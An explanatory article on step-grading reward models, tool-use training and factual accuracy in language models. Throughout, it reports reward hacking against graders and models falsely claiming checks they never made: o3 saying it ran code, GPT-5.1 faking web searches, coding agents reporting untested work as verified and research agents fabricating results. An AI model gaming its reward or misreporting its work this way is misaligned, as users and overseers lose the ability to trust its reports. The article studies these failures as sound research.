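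The labels measure whether a model can still reach the right answer from a step, and it often can from a wrong one. A step counts as good if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it succeeds. At least one attempt from "2 days in a day" would probably end at 12, so that step would count as good. If a model recovers from a certain mistake 20% of the time, the mistake has an 83% chance of being labeled good. On a hard problem, where the model finishes correctly from a sound step only 5% of the time, the sound step has a 66% chance of being labeled bad. When a model is good at correcting itself, more wrong steps are labeled good.

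Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared graders trained on different labels. They scored each grader on finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions, using a measure (F1) that is high only if the grader also approves solutions without errors. They also had each grader choose among eight answers.

| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Accuracy when choosing among eight answers |
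|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's automatic labels | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' automatic labels | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgments | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for training graders to find errors, even though there were fewer of them. Most earlier work tested graders by having them choose among answers. On that test the graders scored about the same, and none beat taking the most common answer (66.2%). A grader can do well on it while approving wrong steps, as long as the final answer is right. When a solution had a right answer but a wrong step, the grader trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. Several published graders gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of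 solutions, which suggests they had become outcome graders in practice.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions where the automatic labels and a language model agreed on the location of the error. Their best grader scored 78.3, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 when they asked it to examine each step. Many things could explain its lead, but the result suggests that a model can become good at finding errors without being trained specifically to grade steps.

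Another approach, PRIME, calculates a reward for each step using only labels for final answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that PRIME also updates the grader with the model's latest solutions. PRIME requires less labelling, but two graders of this general type scored only about 31 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### Steps that only look correct

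The DeepSeek-R1 team tried rewarding each reasoning step early on but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the team's reasons. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. Using a model as the grader also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model under training learns to score well without doing the task better, and the grader then needs retraining.

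*ScalePRM* (2025) describes some models that added another problem to their answer, which the grader assessed instead. They earned perfect scores while their accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero. When the reward included the share of correct steps, models split simple operations into many steps, because a single mistake leaves 95% of 20 steps correct but only 75% of four. Under another version of the reward, models put the whole solution into a single step to score one out of one.

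Models can game a reward for criticism too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model judged answers and got a higher reward when its criticisms matched those made by people. It learned to make too many criticisms so that it would match more of the human ones. After the researchers changed the reward to discourage this, the model eventually began repeating the same criticism. Its reward for criticism rose while its reward for the outcome fell.

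In formal mathematics, developers can avoid using a grader that is easily fooled. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes its step rewards from Lean, a program that checks proofs and reports where one fails. For ordinary text, *What Broke & Why* (2026) suggests giving credit for good behaviour only when the answer is right. In its example, a model earned points for good behaviour even when its answer was wrong, and its total reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. The new rule stops a model from earning points this way, but a model also earns nothing for admitting that its answer is wrong.

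### A prover that grades its own proofs

Many proofs have no final number to compare with a known answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to grade the reasoning. The grader lists the faults it finds, then scores the proof as a whole rather than step by step. It gives 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Experts scored a sample of proofs, and the grader received more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

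This reward had a loophole, because a grader that gave a flawed proof the right score received the full reward even if it had made up the fault. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second grader, which learned from experts to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the proof grader's reward by this judgment. The average quality of the proof grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second grader measured that quality, so part of the improvement may come from the proof grader learning to write critiques that the second grader rates highly. The approach relies on the fact that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one.

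The researchers then turned to the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the proof grader easily found flaws. They trained it with this reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the assessment

The proof grader scores the proof, and the second grader scores the quality of the assessment. An answer in the wrong format scores zero. The table covers only the case where every assessment gets full marks for quality.

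| Proof score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

If the proof is hopeless, the model gets a higher reward for admitting it. If the model can still repair the proof, it gets an even higher reward for doing so. This encourages it to look for faults before it finishes, which a reward for the proof alone does only indirectly.

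The reward encourages an honest verdict, but not calibrated confidence. Suppose the model thinks its proof has a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being worthless. On average, it would earn 60% of the self-assessment points by giving itself a 1, 50% by giving itself a 0.5, and 40% by giving itself a 0. So it does best to claim that the proof is complete. The reward that Damani and colleagues used would have encouraged it to state 60%.

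After training, the model improved its proofs by revising them in response to its own assessments, and the proofs it rated highest were better than average. Using a lot of computation, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. The results came from a long search as well as better checking, since the system began with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 assessments of each proof.

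The more relevant result is that the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs on problems it didn't fully solve. It had learned to stop falsely claiming success, at least when asked. The prompt told it to assess its work and warned it not to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show that it would check its work without being told to.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) builds on this design. It uses a second grader to train a 35-billion-parameter model to find faults in proofs, then accepts a proof only if eight separate readings all find no fault. If one reading misses a subtle flaw 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, all eight will miss it less than 2% of the time. But if each reading also wrongly faults a correct proof 5% of the time, only about two-thirds of correct proofs will pass. The system scored 82.1 on a measure that combines both kinds of error, well above GPT-5.5.

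### Does a reward for correct steps teach checking?

A reward for correct steps mainly teaches a model to avoid mistakes. A check such as "substituting back gives 12, as required" earns no more reward than any other correct step. Under the instructions for PRM800K, a correct step that makes no progress towards the solution is only neutral, and many checks make no such progress.

A missing check doesn't lower the score either, because the grader has no step to evaluate. Graders of medical notes have the same problem. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) uses a separate score for completeness, which was low for a neck strain plan that left out an MRI scan. A developer could add a similar score for whether a solution includes the checks it needs, but someone would have to decide which checks those are.

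Step labels may even discourage self-correction. Uesato and colleagues counted everything after the first major mistake as wrong, and most of PRM800K's labels stop at that point. Multiplying the step probabilities has a similar effect, since one bad step keeps the score low even if the next line repairs it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek-R1 would not have learned to correct itself if step rewards had tightly constrained its reasoning. This is plausible for labels like these, but it is untested. Developers can also write different labels. For example, the instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025), a step grader for several subjects, allow a good step to correct an earlier mistake.

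The evidence on accuracy doesn't show whether grading each step teaches a model to check its work. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a model with 494 million parameters did best on school problems when trained with step rewards alone, scoring 63.7%. Yet a mix of 10% step reward and 90% outcome reward did worse than outcome reward alone. A model can score higher by making fewer mistakes or by catching more of them, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. No study seems to compare how often models catch their own mistakes after training with step rewards and with outcome rewards.

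### Outside mathematics

*PRO-Step* (2026) points out that most step graders still work on formal reasoning, because logic can settle whether a step is correct. If a model looks things up as it reasons, the grader must also judge whether the passages the model found support what it wrote.

VersaPRM extends step grading to other subjects, using labels written by a language model. The labeling model is instructed to mark a step as bad if verifying it would take a lot of effort, such as consulting an obscure reference. A step that gives an accurate but little-known date could therefore be marked as bad. A model rewarded by a grader trained on these labels might learn to leave such dates out, which would reduce false statements but wouldn't teach it to look the dates up.

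*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so graders have to estimate this from the task's outcome. These estimates have the same weakness as Math-Shepherd's labels, because a bad action can still lead to a good result.

Specialised graders are beginning to appear. *BioPRM* (2026) grades every step of a biological protocol, identifies the type of error, and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. The grader for medical notes gave a score of 0.0067 to the model's made-up plan to start a patient on ibuprofen. The plan reads like ordinary medical advice, so a grader can detect the error only by comparing it with a record of the appointment.

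## What do records of tool use teach, and do models report checks they never made?

A grader needs the appointment record to catch an invented ibuprofen plan in a note, and a model writing the note needs the same record to avoid inventing one. Search engines, databases and programs can supply information the model lacks, but rethinking an answer cannot. A model that guesses an obscure person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, however often it rereads the guess. If it uses a date from a web page, and such pages are right 95% of the time, its chance rises to 95%.

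Calculators and programs are slightly different, because the answer to a sum already follows from the numbers in the question. Running code does the calculation more reliably than the model would, but it adds no facts about the world.

### One question, three searches

A tool-use trace is a record of a model calling a tool and reading the result. Some of the best-known early traces came from ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. Using this method, a Google model alternated between writing a thought and searching Wikipedia. One question was which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program Apple originally designed the remote for.

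The model first searched for "Apple Remote" and read that the program was Front Row, a media player. It searched for "Front Row" and found no such page, only a list of similar titles. It picked "Front Row (software)" from the list, read that the program also responds to the keyboard's function keys, and gave those as its answer. When the same model reasoned without searching, it assumed the remote was for Apple TV and answered with the iPhone, iPad and iPod Touch.

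Each result, including the failed search, changed what the model did next. A finished article about Front Row would mention the function keys but not the steps the model took to find them.

ReAct got 27.4% of these questions right, against 29.4% for reasoning alone. But when Yao and colleagues read a sample of wrong answers, they blamed invented facts for 56% of the reasoning-only model's failures and none of the searching model's. The searching model failed in other ways, such as getting an unhelpful result or repeating the same steps.

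### Where the traces come from

The most direct way to get a trace is to record a person. For WebGPT (2021), OpenAI built a text-only web browser and had people use it to answer questions, which produced about 6,000 demonstrations. Each one contains the person's searches, the links they followed, the passages they quoted and the answer they wrote. These demonstrations are close to the record of research that a finished encyclopaedia article leaves out, but they are expensive to make. A version of GPT-3 learned to imitate them, and the researchers then used people's preferences to choose among its answers. People preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

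Toolformer (2023), from researchers at Meta, did without the demonstrators. A model read ordinary web text and proposed places to insert a call to a tool. In one example, the text reports that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, "or 29%", and the model inserts a calculator call for 400 / 1400 just before the 29%. The researchers ran each call and kept it only if it made the following words easier to predict:

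loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold

The loss is −log *p*, as in pretraining. If the model gives "29%" a probability of 0.1 without the calculator's result and 0.8 with it, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.2. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the remaining tool calls inserted. On one set of simple maths problems, it scored 40.4% with its tools and 14.8% with them switched off.

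The calculator call restores a check that the author probably made but didn't publish. A program actually ran this check, whereas the thoughts about the court's protective order were invented. But the filter has the same bias as the formula Ruan and colleagues used to weight thoughts. If the author had miscalculated and written 31%, the correct result would not have helped predict the text, and the filter would probably have dropped the call. Toolformer therefore learned mostly from calls whose results agreed with the text.

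Since 2025, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning with working tools. In Search-R1 (2025), a model writes a query between two markers, a program pauses the model and inserts the search results, and the model continues. It can search several times before answering, and the reward depends on the final answer. The researchers excluded the inserted results from training, so the model learned to write queries and use the results, but not to predict them. This matters for honesty and for stable training, because a model that learns to write plausible search results can fake a search. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did 41% better with this training than with standard ways of supplying search results.

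ReTool (2025) did something similar with a program that runs code. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model first imitated traces containing code, and was then trained on competition problems with a reward for right answers. It scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 40.0% for a version trained to reason in text alone. It also learned to repair its code after an error message. An error message is a much better trigger for a correction than the word "Wait", because it appears only when something has gone wrong.

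### How much do tools improve factual accuracy?

OpenAI's tests from 2025 allow a rough comparison because they measured the same models with and without web access. *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, published by Human Progress, reproduces the figures from a report in *Nature*. In long answers about people or places, 7.9% of claims by the reasoning model o3 were false without browsing and 5.1% with it. For GPT-5, the figures were 1.4% and 0.8%.

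Browsing removed about a third of o3's errors and over 40% of GPT-5's. Without browsing, GPT-5 made about 80% fewer errors than o3, so most of the improvement between the two models came from something other than web access. The older GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, had a lower error rate than either when none of them could browse, at 1.1%, so long reasoning didn't make up for the missing source.

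A source matters more for details that a model is unlikely to remember. When the AI researcher Akari Asai tested GPT-5 without internet access, the model fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, about half GPT-4o's rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations where users had flagged a factual error. The gain was largest at the settings that allow the least reasoning, which suggests that much of it came from more knowledge or less guessing rather than from longer checking.

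### When is a tool worth calling?

A tool call is needless if the model would have been right without it, and missing if the model was wrong and a call would have corrected it. Needless calls are easier to count, because a developer can remove the tool and see whether the answer gets worse. To count missing calls, someone has to work out what the model should have looked up and whether the search would have found it.

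A reward for the final answer does little to discourage needless tool calls, since a right answer earns the same reward however many calls it took. OTC (2025) changed the reward so that a right answer earned more if it took fewer calls. Calls fell by up to 68.3% with about the same accuracy, so many of the calls in those experiments had been unnecessary. SMART (2025) instead used supervised fine-tuning on examples that separate the steps that need a tool from those a model can do from memory. Its models used tools 24% less and performed over 37% better. Models can evidently learn something about when to call a tool, but they don't learn it just by having access to one.

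Rewarding tool calls themselves can make the problem worse. Jayjader, a commenter on the forum Lemmy, quotes OpenAI as saying that a bug in GPT-5.1's training rewarded superficial use of the web tool, so the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. According to the passage, this accounted for most of the deceptive behaviour OpenAI found in the model after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) confirms the behaviour, which OpenAI now tracks under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

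In these cases, GPT-5.1's call to the web tool could not have shown that its answer was wrong, so the call was equivalent to the reflections that only confirm an answer. It would still appear in a log of the model's work, and anyone who only counted calls would conclude that the model had checked.

### Code that never ran

The GPT-5.1 case is a mild example of the third claim, that models write as if they had checked. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported a blatant example in a pre-release version of o3. The model could not run code in these tests, but it often wrote that it had. When a user asked for a large prime number, it gave a number that was not prime and wrote that it had tested it. When the user pointed out the error, the model attributed it to a copying mistake and wrote that it had lost the real prime when it closed the program. In another conversation it wrote that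 it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT.

The model reported a specific check that it had no means of making, which meets the strictest test for the claim. Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models more often claimed to have used code than its ordinary chat models did.

OpenAI tested the same tendency by removing every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. An answer about a missing chart implies that the model looked at the chart, even if it doesn't say so.

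OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two more tests, one with agents working on coding tasks and one with a broken browsing tool. The table shows the share of responses that were deceptive, which OpenAI defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Chart questions without the charts | 87% | 9% |

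OpenAI had changed the training between the two models. It gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding work that needed a network connection the model didn't have, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. OpenAI also disabled tools and removed content that requests referred to.

These training exercises closely resemble the tests, so the table probably overstates how honest the model became in general. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set of unanswerable and badly posed questions that is less like the exercises. GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3.

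The test figures are also far higher than the rates in ordinary use. OpenAI had a program read the reasoning traces from a representative set of real conversations, and it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These rates include minor cases and many kinds of deception besides invented checks, and the program can only catch deception that is visible in the trace.

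The latest models seem to have improved again. In its coding test for Astra, OpenAI checked for false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification and work still going on in the background. When both models reasoned for as long as they could, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it, so the ratios are more informative than the rates would be.

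### What coding agents tell their users

Coding agents can usually run tests, so their reports are a better guide to what happens when a check is possible. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with logs of what the agents did. They found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support. They didn't count a report as unfaithful just because the agent had skipped a test.

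To find out what kinds of claim these were, Yang and colleagues examined a separate collection of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then retracted. Most (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 (3.8%) misreported whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. An invented test run would belong in this group. Another 21 misreported what a check had found.

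The share of invented checks could be higher than this in reports that nobody challenged. Users quickly notice when a program still crashes, but if it works, they have little reason to suspect that a test never ran.

Agents often made these claims after doing real work. In 110 of the 339 claims, they said that something was complete or correct when part of it wasn't, and in 71 they promised behaviour that the program didn't deliver under some condition. In 56, or 17%, they took an edit or a limited check as proof that the program worked. For example, one agent was fixing a plugin that hung on startup. It tested the plugin on its own with a stand-in for the main program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Another agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code, but kept only the lines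 of output containing the word "Checked". It read that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean," though those lines would have looked the same if the tool had found errors.

Agents can also claim that code works when they never ran its final version. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. Six of these came from tasks where the agent built something new. In four of those six, the agent said that code worked or had been verified, but the final version of the code, or the relevant part of it, had never run. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program file that differed from every version it had run. It had probably tested an earlier version, changed it, and reported the old result as though it still applied.

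Agents that write research papers seem to be worse. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected. *Beyond fabrication* separates numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. The second kind is closer to a record-keeping error, and a developer could reduce it by having a program copy results into the paper, though that wouldn't help with the first kind.

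*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes one such case. A DeepSeek model was comparing two historical texts about heredity and environment. Its report says that, as a robustness check, the model catalogued 30 passages in one text and 14 in the other. The code it ran contains no such catalogue, only 10 and 11 features with scores that the model itself had assigned. The report also says that the model coded both texts in full, although the copies it downloaded had been cut short. An AI judge that didn't compare the report with the code gave the report full marks.

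It is unclear whether inaccurate reports are becoming more common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems overall became rarer per user message, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Their share could grow even if they were becoming rarer, as long as other problems declined faster. Inaccurate reports also occurred with faulty code about 1.2 times as often as chance would predict, which matters because users most need an accurate report when the code is faulty.

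### Why report a check that didn't happen?

An obvious explanation for these false reports is that models learn phrases such as "we verified" from finished text, without the work that normally lies behind them. The invented catalogue fits this explanation, because it appears just where a paper would describe a robustness check. The chatbot's claim to own a MacBook is even better evidence, because programmers often mention their computers and it is hard to see why any developer would reward a chatbot for claiming to have one.

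Imitation doesn't explain why the rates differ so much between models. OpenAI's reasoning models and chat models presumably learned from similar web text, yet Transluce found more false claims of running code in the reasoning models. The fall from 87% to 9% on the missing charts is also too large for a change in web text to explain. Post-training can evidently make such false claims less common, and it may earlier have made them more common.

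The reward gives a model a reason to make false claims when the grader can't see what it did. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point, an admission of failure earns nothing, and the grader catches a false claim of success 80% of the time. If there is no penalty for being caught, the false claim still earns 0.2 points on average, so the model does better by lying. If an honest admission earns 0.5, it does better by admitting the failure. This is roughly what OpenAI changed for GPT-5. (An admission can't earn too much on tasks the model could do, or it will learn to give up, which is a good reason to use impossible ones.)

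The GPT-5.1 case comes closest to showing this cause, because OpenAI traced a specific false behaviour to a specific fault in the reward. The nine false reports in *AgentSWE* are also consistent with it. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them. If the agents were merely careless, some should have reported failing at things they had done. But they could also have been honestly overoptimistic, as people tend to be about work they have just finished.

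Yang and colleagues cite a related case in which a model that had to predict a tool's output learned to add assurances of success. These raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. In another experiment they cite, the judge was harder to fool, and a fixed persuasive reply that ignored the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

Transluce suggested a further cause for reasoning models. OpenAI's models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asks how o3 found its prime number, the model has the number and the question, but not the working. It can say that it doesn't know, or it can make up a method that would have produced the answer. This could explain the lost prime and the copying mistake quite well. It can't explain the first false claim, which the model made while its reasoning was still available. It also doesn't fit the agents in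 *AgentSWE*, whose false reports conflicted with actions in the same run. Repeating Transluce's follow-up questions with the earlier reasoning left in would test this explanation directly.

In an essay on OpenAI's o3-mini, Halstead and Westover describe asking the model to run a piece of code exactly as written, which it couldn't do. They report that its reasoning on such requests often reveals intentional deception. They argue that this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules, though they also offer other explanations and ways to test them. If the reasoning includes the fact that the code hasn't been run and the model still claims to have run it, a reminder to check wouldn't help.

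Checking reports against the logs catches the more ordinary false reports fairly well. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. When they had it compare each claim with the records, guided by the kinds of error they had already found, it flagged 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. So a current model can do much of this checking when asked. But the checker was separate from the agents that wrote the reports, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would judge its own report.

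Yang and colleagues warn against simply rewarding agents for passing such a check, because an agent could learn to write false claims that the detector misses, or to leave out real achievements along with the doubtful ones. They prefer reports that state the evidence and its limits. In the plugin case, the agent could have written that the plugin started with a stand-in for the main program, and that nobody had yet tried it with the real one.

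## Does checking learned on mathematics and code carry over to facts?

Developers often use maths and code to teach models to check their work, because a program can mark the answers. Some of what a model learns this way, such as doubting its first answer, could plausibly help with facts. But a model can check a sum using the numbers it was given, whereas it can only catch a wrong birthday if it has stored something about the right one or can look it up.

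### Recognising a fact without recalling it

A model can store a fact well enough to recognise it but not well enough to produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compare this to human memory, since people can often pick out of a list a name they couldn't recall unaided. They distinguish checking a fact by recognising it from computational checks, such as testing a solution.

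Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and fine-tuned eight open-weight models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they asked the models either to name the cure or to judge whether a proposed cure was correct. The models learned to judge before they learned to name, though with enough training most became good at both. When the researchers later trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to judge declined more slowly.

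Commercial models also partly know some facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When they showed it a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones. If it checked its own answers this well and withheld the ones it rejected, then out of 100 games it would keep 40 of its 50 right scores and 6 of its 50 wrong ones, so 87% of the scores it gave would be right. This estimate is optimistic, because a wrong score the model produced itself probably looks more plausible to it than one a researcher altered.

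So a model may have an unused ability to check half-known facts. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often models produced the right fact, or to how well they judged proposed facts overall. It did make OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. Models could neither produce nor recognise the least documented facts.

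Checking from memory can also fail when the memory is missing. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models spot invented citations. When the real citations in the test dated from 2021–2023, Mistral Large caught 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 25% of the real ones. When the real citations dated from 2024–2025, it caught 95% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 79% of the real ones. It apparently flagged citations because they were unfamiliar, which works badly for papers too recent to appear much in the training text.

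### Reasoning models on factual questions

If checking carried over from maths, reasoning models should do better on factual questions than the models they were built from. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that only some do. They tested the models, without giving them documents to consult, on ordinary trivia from TriviaQA and on harder questions from SimpleQA, which were selected because they were difficult for GPT-4. The table shows the accuracy of the original model and the reasoning model in six of their comparisons.

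| How the developer trained the reasoning | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example traces, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Example traces, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
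| Example traces only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Llama 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Example traces only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Llama 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models that had both kinds of training improved on both sets, while models with only one kind mostly got worse. But Yao and colleagues compared finished models from different developers, and these models differed in much more than the order of training. They acknowledge that they would have to train the models themselves to test this properly.

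Their cleanest comparison uses a single model, Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a trace. Writing a trace raised its accuracy from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA and from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA. These gains are real but small compared with the improvement a trace brought on planted errors in Tsui's tests.

The scores also measure accuracy rather than hallucination, so a missing answer counts the same as a false one. A model trained only with reinforcement learning, when asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, repeated the same wrong quotation until it reached its length limit and never gave an answer. Yao and colleagues found such repetition in 15–18% of that model's wrong answers, compared with about 6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. A model that keeps repeating a wrong idea has nothing new to check it against, though the repetition may look like rechecking.

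In another example, a model had to name the founder of the jazz band the Red Hot Peppers. In its trace, it settled on Freddie Keppard but noted that it wasn't entirely confident. It then told the user that the founder was Fred Hager, without mentioning any doubt. (The paper gives Keppard as the correct answer, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton.) Such mismatches between trace and answer were rare, at no more than 5% of wrong answers in any of the three models examined. At least three-quarters of the wrong answers showed neither fault, so the models may not have known the facts in many of those cases.

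OpenAI's o3 fits the less encouraging results. Yao and colleagues note that OpenAI observed more hallucination in o3 than in the earlier o1, and o3 did worse than GPT-4o in the tests without browsing.

Training on maths could even encourage guessing, because the problems normally have a known answer and giving up is never rewarded. A model that carried this habit over to factual questions would keep trying to answer when it should abstain. This would fit o3's frequent failure to abstain on AbstentionBench, but there is no comparable result from before o3's reasoning training, so the benchmark can't show that the training was the cause.

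### What maths traces do teach

Fine-tuning on maths traces can improve a model's work in other subjects, given enough training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 maths problems, using only traces that ended in the right answer. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths but had gained little in programming and science and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had improved in all of these. Studies that stop training early can therefore miss later transfer.

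Traces from Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used, also raised the model's score on graduate-level science questions, from 44.1% to 53.0%, although they contained no science. This is good evidence that a habit such as backtracking can carry over to another subject. Weaker models benefited much less and tended to copy the length of the traces without the habits that made them useful.

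The evidence on facts is harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues used HaluEval, which tests models on recognising hallucinated text rather than producing facts. They also trained models on the same solutions with the thinking removed, to see how much the thinking mattered.

| Base model | Before | After solutions without thinking | After full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.7% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
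| Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 56.2% | 71.3% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 60.6% | 69.1% | 76.1% |

The thinking added 15 points for Qwen3-8B but only 2 for Qwen3-14B. Some of the rise may have little to do with checking, because both models began close to the 50% expected from guessing yes or no and may have needed to learn how to handle the question. For Qwen3-14B, a training schedule that gave worse results in maths and science gave a better HaluEval score (75.2%), so HaluEval scores don't simply rise with reasoning skill.

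Traces alone helped here but mostly hurt in the comparisons by Yao and colleagues, possibly because the tasks differ. HaluEval and multiple-choice science questions give the model something to judge, while SimpleQA makes it produce a name or date itself. A habit of comparing candidates would help more with judging answers than with producing them. Ren and colleagues could test this explanation by giving their trained models the SimpleQA questions.

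### How often do current models guess?

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reported that a new Google model had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. But the firm's own announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gives Carbon a rate of 11%. An earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a rate of 4%, so Voss probably confused the two.

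The rate is also easy to misunderstand. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Because the formula leaves out right answers, the rate is not the share of the model's answers that are false. The next table converts the published figures into results per 100 questions, rounded to whole numbers.

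| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

Carbon's rate is nearly three times Argon's, but Carbon gets ten more questions right and about three more wrong, which many users would accept. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that writes no reasoning trace, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the test, at 1%.

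The test's overall score is more informative because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a 1-point penalty in the scheme by Kalai and colleagues. The cautious Argon and the bolder Opus 5.5 score almost the same, at 46 and 48. Without a penalty, Opus would lead by 65 to 48, but a 3-point penalty would put Argon ahead by about 42 to 13. Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

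Models have improved a lot by this measure. In the first published results, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 on the newer version, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

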